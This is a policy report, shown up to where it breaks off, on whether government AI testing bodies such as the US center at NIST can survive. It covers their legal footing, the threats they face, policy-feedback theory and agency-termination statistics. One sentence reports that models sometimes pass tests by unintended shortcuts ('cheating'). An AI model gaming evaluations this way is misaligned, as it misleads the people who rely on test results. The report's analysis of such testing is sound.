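# Which groups would defend an AI safety institution after it is created

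## AI testing bodies and the ways they can be ended or weakened

An AI testing body is a government unit that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in late 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea have since set up their own. These bodies are small. Most need a developer's consent to access a model, and they cannot stop a company from releasing one. Most also exist because of decisions that a later government can reverse without the legislature's approval.

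Whether an AI testing body outlasts its founders depends partly on its legal basis and partly on who will fight for it. A *constituency* is a group outside an agency that benefits from its work and is willing to spend money, effort or political capital to protect it. A software company that reads a government test report before choosing a model benefits from the agency that published it, but the company belongs to the agency's constituency only if it is willing to lobby, testify or pay to keep the reports coming.

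### From access to a reported result

Where no law requires developers to share unreleased models, a testing body has to negotiate for access, usually through a memorandum of understanding that sets out what the testers may see and when. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements of this kind, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. Evaluation by an outside body before release, called pre-deployment testing, lets the developer fix the problems testers find before the model reaches the public.

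Developers have also agreed to supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions to measure what a model can do, because a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will do badly on a chemical weapons test however much chemistry it has learned. They also need the version with its safeguards intact to measure how well those safeguards work.

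The testers then pick the dangers they care about and build tasks around them. For a cybersecurity test, they might give the model vulnerable software and a set of tools, and record whether it breaks in. For biology, they might ask troubleshooting questions that come up in a real laboratory. Testers compare models with one another because a single score means little by itself. When the US center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in spring 2026, it combined nine public benchmarks with an internal test of moving software tools from one programming language to another. Scores can also be misleading, because models sometimes reach a correct answer by a shortcut the test's designers didn't intend. The center's researchers have written about this problem, which they call cheating.

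A testing body can send its results to the developer, to other government agencies or to the public. Under the 2024 agreements, the institute planned to suggest to OpenAI and Anthropic how to make their models safer. Other agencies may want the same findings for defence or intelligence work. Everyone else relies on public reports, including companies deciding which model to buy and researchers who want to check the method. An official can stop the public reports without affecting what developers and other agencies receive.

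### The US center and its legal footing

The American body, currently named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It has had three names in three years, so this report calls it "the US center" throughout.

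The mandate of the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is broader than testing. On its page for the center, NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign systems for hidden backdoors and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is in tension with finding fault with the same companies' products. In slides from March, NIST (2026) put the spread of AI through the US economy first among the center's focus areas. This mixed mandate may reduce the center's credibility as a tester somewhat,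 but it also widens the range of groups that stand to gain from the center.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order of October 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST (NIST, 2025). CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* disclosed that it had also renegotiated its older agreements. The center received its third name that autumn, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies were applying the order unevenly.

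An American agency normally depends on two kinds of federal law. An *authorization* establishes the agency and its powers, and a yearly *appropriation* funds it. The US center has an appropriation but no authorization of its own. NIST is authorized, and Congress added AI standards to its duties in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so the Commerce Department could house a testing unit there without a new statute. Because no statute establishes the unit itself, a commerce secretary can also rename it, rewrite its mission or dissolve it.

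The center's budget is modest. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year, though appropriators would still decide how much it actually receives each year. The House science committee advanced the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

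More ambitious proposals have followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three in early December. Each would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and most measures in the bill they consider strongest would not take effect for 18 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is in much the same legal position as the American center. British ministers created it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without an act of Parliament, and they can reorganise it the same way. The EU AI Office is harder to undo. The European Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024 and could rearrange it at any time, but the EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and impose fines.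 Those powers would remain until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to amend the law.

### Six threats, from repeal to silence

Threats to a testing body differ in how much of it would survive, how many people have to agree to them, and how long they take. The last two differences matter a good deal to anyone hoping to organise a defence.

Repeal of an authorizing statute does the most lasting damage, because only another statute can bring the body back. In the United States, repeal takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it. Senate opponents can usually require 60 votes, so the process tends to take months at least. The US center has no statute to repeal, but this leaves it more exposed to the other threats, because a statute also gives outsiders grounds to sue when an administration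 tries to close a body unilaterally. *Actions Taken by U.S. Representative Ed Case in Opposition to Trump Administration* (2026), from Case's office, lists lawsuits over the US Agency for International Development, the Department of Education and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The list comes from an opponent of the administration and shows only that such suits exist. Still, a plaintiff defending the center would have no founding law to cite.

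Revocation is far quicker. If a body rests on an executive order, the president can withdraw the order alone and in a day. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 and, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), also signed an order that month to reverse his predecessor's AI policies. The AI Safety Institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it, although the order had prompted the department to do so. The nearest equivalent to revocation for the US center is therefore a decision by the commerce secretary, which could come just as fast.

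Congress can end almost any body by declining to fund it. Authorization does not prevent this, because Congress decides funding every year. An administration may try to act sooner by withholding money that Congress has already granted, and Case's office also lists a lawsuit over such a freeze. A flat budget weakens a body more slowly. The center's funding stayed at $10 million while the number of developers with announced testing agreements rose from two to five. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center needed more resources to recruit, since the experts it wants can easily earn more at private companies.

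A small technical unit can also lose its people while its budget stays intact. A secretary or president can remove a director overnight, and specialists can resign whenever they get a better offer. Rebuilding the staff takes much longer, particularly at government salaries. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired that director within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since served as the center's acting head while also running the institute.

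Transferring work leaves a testing body's staff in place but gives their task to another agency. The president can order a transfer, and the receiving agencies need weeks or months to take over. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the order does not mention CAISI. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August the NSA had a key part in the new voluntary testing program.

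A government can also weaken a testing body by moving the people who direct its work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan in October to transfer three senior CAISI officials. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. The center can lose control of its agenda this way even if every test still carries its name.

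A ban on publishing is formally the mildest measure. It needs no law, order or budget, only an instruction from a senior official, and it can take effect the same day. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising that report, added that the center would probably go on evaluating models internally. Officials increasingly feared that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and detailed results might show an attacker where to look, so there was an argument for the pause. It was also incomplete, as NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on June 16, a week after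 the Journal's story. Even so, by November ABC News was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

### Survival and function

A body *survives* if it still exists, and it keeps its *function* if it can still test, report and be believed. Repeal, revocation and loss of money mainly threaten survival, while the other three can take away a body's function even if it survives.

By late 2026 the US center had survived, with its budget, its place in NIST and agreements with five leading developers. It continued testing but had largely stopped reporting publicly, and its results had become harder to trust because CAISSI officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps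 more money. Both could be right, and the center would then be more secure as an institution but less useful as a source of public evidence.

An institution authorized by statute can still be weakened. Congress established the Education Department's research arm by statute in 2002, yet Turner (2026), in *Investigation details Trump administration's efforts to dismantle classroom research*, reported on a congressional watchdog's account of how the administration set about dismantling it. A statute makes formal closure harder and gives defenders something to enforce, but it does much less to retain experienced staff or keep reports coming out.

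Attacks on a testing body's work tend to be quick and private, which makes it hard for a constituency to respond. A repeal bill or a budget cut passes through committees, where lobbyists can read the text and find allies before the vote. An instruction to stop publishing usually becomes known only after it has taken effect. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to allow CAISI's research to be published where possible, in a letter sent 17 days after the first press report of the publishing halt (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

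Groups that want the center to exist may want different things from it. Suppose the center stops publishing reports but keeps its name, staff and budget. A developer that receives private feedback on its own model loses little and may even prefer the change, but a hospital or bank that relied on the reports to choose a model loses nearly everything the center gave it.

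## How a public agency acquires groups that defend it

For most public programs, few of the groups that later defend the program are organised when the legislature votes on it, and many organise because of it. A hospital that chooses an AI model based on a government test report, for example, had no stake in such reports until a government began to publish them. Political scientists use the term *policy feedback* for the way a new policy changes who organises for or against it.

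E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book on American tariffs that "new policies create a new politics", and Kellow (2015), in *From Policy Typologies to Policy Feedback*, credits him with being the first to treat policy as a cause of politics as well as a result. People who design public bodies still tend to neglect this effect of policy on politics. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, criticize policy analysts for asking whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will build supporters afterwards.

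### From benefit to resistance

A lot of later work builds on *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993). A policy gives some people money, authority or useful information, which gives them a reason to organise and sometimes the means. In one of Pierson's examples, taken from the political scientist Theda Skocpol, Congress made pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War more generous, and the veterans then organised to demand further improvements.

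Benefits can also change how people see themselves. Suzanne Mettler studied veterans who went to college or trained under the G.I. Bill of 1944. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* summarises her finding that the law made veterans more active citizens, especially those from poorer backgrounds who would otherwise have been less likely to attend college. They came away with a strong sense of civic obligation. This kind of effect probably matters less to a testing body than material gain does, because a testing body deals mainly with companies and specialists.

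People also arrange their affairs around a policy over time, which makes it harder to undo. Pierson calls this lock-in and illustrates it with pensions. Since 1939, American workers' Social Security contributions have paid for the pensions of people already retired. Moving to private accounts would have forced one generation to pay twice, once for its parents' retirement and once for its own, so Ronald Reagan could not privatise the system on a large scale. Britain had not built up a comparable earnings-related scheme by the 1980s, so the double payment would have been much smaller, and Margaret Thatcher could shift pensions a long way towards private provision.

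Agencies don't acquire defenders automatically. Pierson conceded that the research showed feedback could occur but not how often it did, and Patashnik and Zelizer describe several ways it fails. In the 1960s, the Model Cities program was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors widened it until 227 congressional districts were eligible, without increasing total funding. Each place got so little that nobody fought hard for the program, and the government merged it into another funding stream a few years later.

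### The arithmetic of defending an agency

Even a group with a large combined stake in an agency may do nothing to defend it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign saves an agency, everyone who benefits from the agency gains, including those who contributed nothing. Each member of a large group therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, and if they all do, there is no campaign.

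A simple condition captures the choice. A group will defend an agency when

ΔP × V > C

where ΔP is the rise in the agency's odds of survival that the group's effort would bring, V is what the agency is worth to the group, and C is the cost of the effort. V counts only what the group would lose after turning to the best substitute. A company that could buy an equally good test from a private laboratory for $50,000 would value a free government test at no more than $50,000, however much it relied on the results.

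Suppose an agency is worth $20 million to one firm, and a lobbying campaign costing $200,000 would raise the agency's chance of survival by five percentage points. The firm's expected gain is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million, five times the campaign's cost. The firm would break even if the campaign raised the chance by one point.

Suppose instead that 10,000 companies use the agency's reports and each gains $500 from them. Their combined stake is $5 million, so the same campaign is worth $250,000 to them, and as a group they ought to pay for it. Each would pay $20 and could expect $25 in return. But a company that keeps its $20 shrinks the campaign by only one part in 10,000, which lowers its own expected gain by a quarter of a cent. Every company faces the same choice, so none of them pays. An organiser who could make them all pay would still lose money if finding and billing them cost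 more than $5 per company. For one company to gain by running the campaign alone, its stake would have to exceed $4 million, 8,000 times what it is.

Large firms have a milder version of this problem. If five firms each have $20 million at stake, any of them would profit from paying for the $200,000 campaign alone, but would profit more if a rival paid. If one campaign is enough and the firms decide separately, game theory gives a rough estimate of the risk that none of them pays. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, each stays out about 67% of the time, because at that rate paying and waiting are equally attractive. The chance that all five stay out is then about 13%, compared with 4% for two firms and 17% for ten.

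The risk is much greater when the campaign costs more than any one firm expects to gain. If the price rose to $3 million and the effect stayed at five points, the five firms together would expect to gain $5 million. With the cost split evenly, each would pay $600,000 and expect to come out $400,000 ahead. But if the campaign's effect shrinks in proportion to its budget, a firm that withholds its share saves $600,000 and loses only $200,000 in expected value, so all five have a reason to hold back. A single much larger firm with $80 million at stake would expect to gain $4 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself, and the smaller firms would benefit without paying.

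Groups get round the problem by offering something that only members receive, which Olson called a selective incentive. Pierson traces the strength of AARP, the American lobby for older people, partly to the health insurance it sold. Retirees joined for the insurance, which gave AARP a membership it could speak for. In Sweden, trade unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join a union. Governments sometimes start such groups themselves. Olson held that the government created the American Farm Bureau, which became one of the most powerful lobbies in Congress.

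The same condition applies to an agency's publishing function, if ΔP is the increase in the probability that the agency keeps publishing and V is the value of publication alone. V may be close to zero for a developer that gets its feedback privately.

### Who pays and who gains

Political scientists have also tried to predict the kind of conflict a policy will cause from its design. Theodore Lowi sorted policies into types in the 1960s, and James Q. Wilson later proposed a simpler scheme based on whether the costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

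| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | *Interest-group politics*: organised groups fight each other, as over labour law | *Client politics*: a small group defends its benefit and few people notice the cost, as with farm subsidies |
| **Benefits go to many** | *Entrepreneurial politics*: a few organised losers face a scattered public, as with clean air rules and AI testing | *Majoritarian politics*: most people pay and most people gain, as with Social Security |

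Like clean air rules, AI testing spreads its benefits across the whole population and puts most of the burden on a few companies. Its main benefit is a somewhat lower risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms. The handful of developers being tested have to give staff time, grant access to unreleased models and risk an embarrassing result. Taxpayers also pay, but the US center's $10 million budget comes to about three cents per American.

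In Wilson's account, such policies usually need an entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who speaks for the scattered beneficiaries, often after a scandal or disaster. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that the public's interest tends to fade after a reform passes, just as the groups that lost money are gathering resources for the next political fight. They add that the direct beneficiaries of such a policy seldom become an effective force, because each person has too little at stake.

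The table is a simplification, and AI testing fits its cell only roughly. Developers can refuse voluntary tests, which keeps their costs down, and some may gain from being tested. A policy's place in the table can also change. If insurers, auditors or developers begin to earn money from an agency's work, its benefits become more concentrated and its politics start to resemble those in the top row. These groups defend an agency much better than the general public does, but they may also try to steer it in their own interest.

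### Why airline deregulation lasted and tax reform did not

Some policies with diffuse benefits do last. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed several American reforms after Congress passed them and argued that the durable ones had changed the politics around them. They broke up the alliance of officials, legislators and firms that had run the old policy, which would otherwise have fought the reform again in every Congress. They also led companies to compete and invest under the new rules, so that the companies came to depend on those rules.

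Airline deregulation met both conditions. For about forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. These controls shielded the industry from competition. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended them and abolished the board, so an airline that wanted the old protection back would have had no agency to lobby. Patashnik writes in the book that deregulation "destroyed the structural underpinnings of the old policy subsystem" (quoted in Kamarck, *Reinventing Reform*).

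Under the board, airlines had mostly flown passengers directly between cities, sometimes with stops along the way, according to The American Prospect (1992). After deregulation they rebuilt their networks around hubs, where passengers from many cities change planes. Larger hubs have an advantage because each new spoke adds a connection to every city already in the network, so a hub with 50 spokes links 1,275 pairs of cities. One airline usually came to dominate each hub. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, also points to the computer reservation systems that airlines developed, and reports that American Airlines at one time had some 540,000 published fares. Hubs and pricing systems like these are worth far less to an airline that cannot choose its own routes and fares. The airlines therefore had a more concentrated interest in keeping deregulation than travellers did,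 since its benefits to travellers were spread across many people.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, was partly undone. Congress removed many tax breaks that favoured particular groups and used the money to lower rates for everyone. Specialists and members of both parties supported the law. But Congress didn't change how it wrote tax bills, so the lobbyists who had won the old breaks could come back for new ones. Patashnik and Zelizer note that even George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. Kamarck cites a presidential panel's finding that by 2005 there had been more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed parts of the 1986 law. Few companies had built anything that depended on a simple tax code, while each new exemption was worth a great deal to the firms that asked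 for it.

Patashnik chose these cases knowing how they had ended, so they illustrate his conditions better than they test them. The airline case is also an awkward model for protecting an agency, because the policy that lasted was deregulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board was abolished even though it had protected a concentrated industry for four decades. An AI testing body that wanted the same kind of support would need companies to make investments that made its continued work valuable to them, as the airlines' investments in hubs made the freedom to choose routes valuable.

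### The Medicare law that lasted 16 months

A new policy can also create more opposition than support, and this can destroy it. Political scientists call this negative or self-undermining feedback, and they often cite the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 as an example. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled Americans. The act limited what patients paid for long hospital stays and doctors' bills, and it promised coverage for prescription drugs. According to California Healthline, the House voted for it 328 to 72 and the Senate 86 to 11. Congress repealed it in November 1989.

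Most of the opposition to the law came from how it was financed. Beneficiaries themselves had to pay for the new coverage (Morreale 1991, *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*). Everyone paid a small extra premium, starting at $4 a month, and a surcharge that rose with income tax, up to $800 a year for an individual, was to raise 63% of the total. About two-fifths of older people would have owed the surcharge, and only 5 or 6% would have paid the maximum.

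Many of those who had to pay for the program needed it least. Among enrollees with family incomes of $25,000 or more, 87% already had private insurance to fill Medicare's gaps, compared with 44% of those with incomes under $5,000. Premiums also rose in 1989, although the drug coverage would only phase in between 1991 and 1993. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by March 1989 a coalition of about 40 groups, which said it represented some 18 million people, was organising against the surcharge. AARP criticised the surcharge but still supported the act.

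Far more people stood to gain than to lose. Moon (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, estimated that the poorer 70% of enrollees would have spent less out of pocket overall. They did not mount a comparable defence, partly because their gains were harder to see. The Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Benefit Repeal to Boost Costs for Some* (1989) reported that fewer than about 500,000 of the 33 million beneficiaries stayed in hospital for more than 60 days each year. Everyone else would probably not need the unlimited hospital coverage that year, but the surcharge would appear on a tax bill in April. Opponents also falsely told retirees that they would all owe the full $800. Patashnik and Zelizer report that support fell even among poorer people who had the most to gain.

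In October 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 for repeal, according to a news report quoted in ACA Signups' *FLASHBACK*. The Senate at first wanted to drop the surcharge and keep the hospital benefits, but it accepted repeal the following month. Congress kept the act's expansion of Medicaid, the health program for the poor, to more pregnant women and infants, and its protections for the spouses of nursing home residents. General taxes, not the surcharge, paid for those provisions, which supports the view that the surcharge led to the repeal of the rest. Morreale also lists other causes, including the act's failure to cover long-term nursing care, the expense older people feared most.

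Regulation can unite opponents in a similar way. Pierson cites David Vogel's history of the American environmental and safety laws of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once. Executives who had lobbied for their own industries discovered a common interest and formed or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce to pursue it. A compulsory testing regime that imposed costs on every AI developer from its first day, but benefited the public some years later, would risk uniting developers against it.

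### A body that only measures and publishes

A testing body with no power to license, fund or forbid anything should, on this reasoning, have few committed defenders. Its reports are free, so a company can read them even if it did nothing to defend the body. Most readers are like the user with $500 at stake. A large bank might gain far more from a report, but it could also hire a private tester, so its stake in the public body would be only what it would lose by switching to one.

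Such a body should also have few committed enemies. Voluntary testing places little burden on developers, and a firm with a poor result has a strong reason to want that report withheld but much less reason to fund a campaign to abolish the tester. Neglect, such as a flat budget, unfilled posts or reports that stop appearing, should therefore be more common than repeal. The US center's experience in 2026 appears to fit this pattern but only weakly supports the theory, because officials had a security argument for the publishing halt that did not depend on anyone's lobbying.

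The prediction changes once other people's decisions depend on the agency's test results. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million on a pricing system built around those results and would lose all of it if the testing stopped. The campaign in the earlier example would now be worth $250,000 to that insurer alone, more than the $200,000 it costs. An auditor that has trained staff in the agency's methods, or a supplier that has redesigned a product to pass its tests, would be in a similar position. Daniel Carpenter has argued that the US Food and Drug Administration's reputation won it supporters, but a firm that has already invested in using an agency's work has a more dependable reason to defend it.

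These investments take years, so they do little to protect an agency that is threatened sooner. Pierson expected feedback to matter most in fields where few interest groups were established yet, because even a small early lead tends to grow. AI policy is probably still young enough for this to apply, but the early lead could as easily go to developers who would prefer not to be tested.

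## How fast new agencies gain protection

Companies may need several years to build an agency's work into their own, and many new agencies do not last that long. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies the United States created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by December 1997, or 59%, although the article prints 62%.

Political scientists had long believed almost the opposite. Their main evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which compared the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 agencies on the earlier list, 27 (about 15%) had disappeared by 1973, or roughly 0.3% a year. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years (one agency existing for one calendar year), so 251 endings come to about 3.8% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

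### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Most of the gap between Kaufman and Lewis probably comes from how each chose agencies to count. Kaufman took a snapshot of the agencies that existed at one time, which overrepresents long-lived ones. If a government creates two agencies every year, one that lasts 5 years and one that lasts 50, half of all its agencies close at the age of five. But after 50 years, a snapshot on any given day will contain 5 short-lived agencies and 50 long-lived ones, so about 91% will be long-lived. Kaufman's method also missed every agency that was created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis counted agencies from the year they were created, so that count included the short-lived ones.

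Kaufman's agencies were also a sturdier group. All of them were inside cabinet departments, which may shelter agencies, and many performed basic state functions that no government was likely to give up. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) quotes Kaufman's admission that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

Lewis's figure also needs care, because an agency can end while its work continues. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, nor did moving an intact agency to another department. In most of the endings, the work passed to someone else. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. When it closed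 the National Biological Service, most of the staff moved to the US Geological Survey.

This measure can misclassify an AI testing body in either direction. It might count a testing unit as ended if the unit merged into a larger agency and carried on testing, and it would count a unit as alive if it kept its name but stopped publishing. Carpenter and Lewis reanalysed the same data in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004). They deliberately left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffectual, cases they considered rare and often a prelude to closure. The figures therefore show whether agencies survived, but very little about whether they still did their work.

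### What an election does to the risk

These studies measure danger with the *hazard rate*, the probability that an agency ends at a given age if it has lasted until then. In formal terms,

h(t) = lim (Δt → 0) Pr(agency ends between t and t + Δt | it still exists at t) / Δt

With yearly data, the hazard rate is the number of agencies that close during a year divided by the number open at its start. If 100 agencies reach their third birthday and 4 close before their fourth, the hazard rate at age three is 4% a year. The chance of surviving several years is the product of the chances of surviving each year.

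Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a condition multiplies the hazard rate without assuming how that rate changes with age. The rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, because an agency's supporters then had no branch from which to block a closure. Lewis put the combined increase at 236%, more than tripling the rate, for the worst case, in which one party controlled both branches when the agency was created and the other party controlled both later.

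The effects of these multipliers accumulate over a presidential term. An agency with a 4% yearly risk of termination in friendly conditions, close to the average in Lewis's data, has an 85% chance of lasting four years. That chance falls to about 76% under a president of the other party and to about 56% after a complete reversal.

Federal programs show a similar pattern. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) tracked the domestic programs that Congress established between 1971 and 2003 and found that restructuring and termination were both common. A Congress was most likely to change, cut or end a program when its partisan make-up differed sharply from that of the Congress that had passed it. The paper also found large changes in programs' funding, which counts of agencies don't measure.

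A friendly government does not guarantee a new agency's survival. Boin and colleagues studied the 63 federal organisations that appeared in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Of those that ended, 83% ended under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress. Some of these were relief agencies that had little left to do once the Depression passed, so the New Deal is an unusual test. But it shows that the party that created an agency will close it when its purpose seems to have gone, so a change of party is only one of the threats to a new agency.

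### Survival over one, two and three presidential terms

A later article gives enough detail to turn the estimates into odds. Lewis (2004), in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, modelled how long agencies last using a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of an agency's lifetime follows a bell curve. The chance of surviving to age t is

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

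where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, σ is 1.39, and μ depends on how the agency was set up. For an agency that an executive order, a departmental order or a reorganisation plan created, μ is 2.26. A statute adds 0.49. A fixed term for the agency's head adds 0.43, and exemption from normal budget review by the White House budget office adds 1.41. The table applies the formula to a permanent agency that has a single head and does not regulate anyone.

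| How the agency was set up | Survives 4 years | Survives 8 years | Survives 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | 74% | 55% | 44% |
| Statute | 84% | 69% | 58% |
| Statute, and a fixed term for the head | 90% | 79% | 69% |
| Statute, and exemption from White House budget review | 98% | 93% | 89% |

On these figures, a typical agency without a statute has a slightly better than even chance of outlasting two presidential terms. A law such as H.R. 9363 would move the US center from the top row to the second, raising its chance of survival by about 10 percentage points over one term and 14 over three. Carpenter and Lewis found that, compared with agencies resting on an executive order, the risk of termination was about 32% lower for those resting on a departmental order, the nearest match to the US center, and about 65% lower for statutory agencies.

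Judging by the table, age alone also seems to give an agency little protection in its first twelve years. An executive-created agency has a 26% chance of ending in its first four years. If it survives those, it has a 25% chance of ending in the next four, and then 21% in the four after that. For a statutory agency, the corresponding risks are 16%, 18% and 16%.

These numbers are rough. The estimate for fixed terms is imprecise, and only 39 agencies escaped normal budget review, many of them government corporations or arms of Congress. The data stop in 1997 and leave out research institutions and offices too small for the official government manual, so a small testing unit inside NIST might not have qualified. Evidence from the New Deal bodies is mixed. Those that rested on an executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, against 36.9 for those Congress created by law. But only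 eight rested on such an order, and Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of legal origin after controlling for other features.

A founding statute may reflect support for an agency as well as protect it. A group strong enough to win a founding law for an agency in 1970 was probably still around to defend it in 1975. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did and the politics when it was created, but acknowledged that the ideal control would be the strength of its clientele, for which no measure existed. Some of the ten-point advantage of a statute may therefore come from the group that obtained it. A testing body that got its statute during a brief period of bipartisan agreement, without such a group behind it, might gain a smaller advantage than the one in the table.

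### Is there a most dangerous age?

Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi, two earlier writers on bureaucracy, expected an agency to be in most danger when it was new and to grow safer as it built ties with the people it served. Theories of agency design instead suggest that if the founders protect an agency well, the danger should start low and rise as their coalition breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, based on how politicians learn. Agencies rarely make the news, and when they do it is usually because something has gone wrong. Closing an agency is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse, so a politician with doubts has reason to wait for more evidence. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise as failures come to light, and fall again once the worst agencies are gone.

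To test this, they estimated the risk of closure separately for each year of age up to 20, using 398 agencies that were not meant to be temporary. The odds of closure in the fifth year were about twice those in the first and about two and a half times those in the ninth. These estimates account for changes in party control, so the arrival of a hostile government does not explain the pattern on its own.

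The pattern of risk by age is much less clear than the theory predicts. The difference in risk between the first year and the fifth is barely significant at the 10% level. The risk in the second year was as high as in the fifth, and it rose again around the twelfth. Carpenter and Lewis put the peak at five years in their abstract and at 12 in their conclusion. A cautious reading is that a new agency has about a year of relative safety, followed by a decade or so in which no particular age is safe.

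Average risk can fall even if no agency becomes any safer, so the later decline may not be due to constituencies forming, which was Downs's explanation. Suppose that half of 100 new agencies face a constant yearly risk of 10% and the other half face 1%. The average starts at 5.5%. After ten years, about 17 of the higher-risk agencies and 45 of the lower-risk ones remain, so the average has dropped to 3.5%. Carpenter and Lewis had no measure of interest-group support, and noted that collecting one would mean tracking each agency's allies through some 6,500 agency-years.

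They did find that large budget deficits made closures less likely, even though politicians often defend closures as a way to save money. When the budget balance was $100 billion higher, in 1995 dollars, the hazard rate for closure was about 50% higher. They attribute this to the upfront costs of shutting an agency, which include severance pay, transferring its work and concessions to its supporters. The result weakened when they controlled for how many new agencies the government was creating, so it may partly reflect reorganisations in years when the budget was healthier. Still, a tight federal budget alone does not seem to make an agency more likely to be closed.

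Some protections also take time to work. New Deal bodies outside any existing department faced a higher risk of termination than others for about their first five and a half years, and a lower risk afterwards. Organisations run by a board showed the same reversal at around six and a half years. One possible reason is that a young agency benefits from a parent department that will argue for it until it has enough standing to do without one. Sunset clauses, which set an expiry date, had no significant effect on how long an organisation lasted.

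### Three agencies under attack

The statistics contain no information about defenders, so it has to come from individual cases. Three American agencies had very different support when their opponents moved against them.

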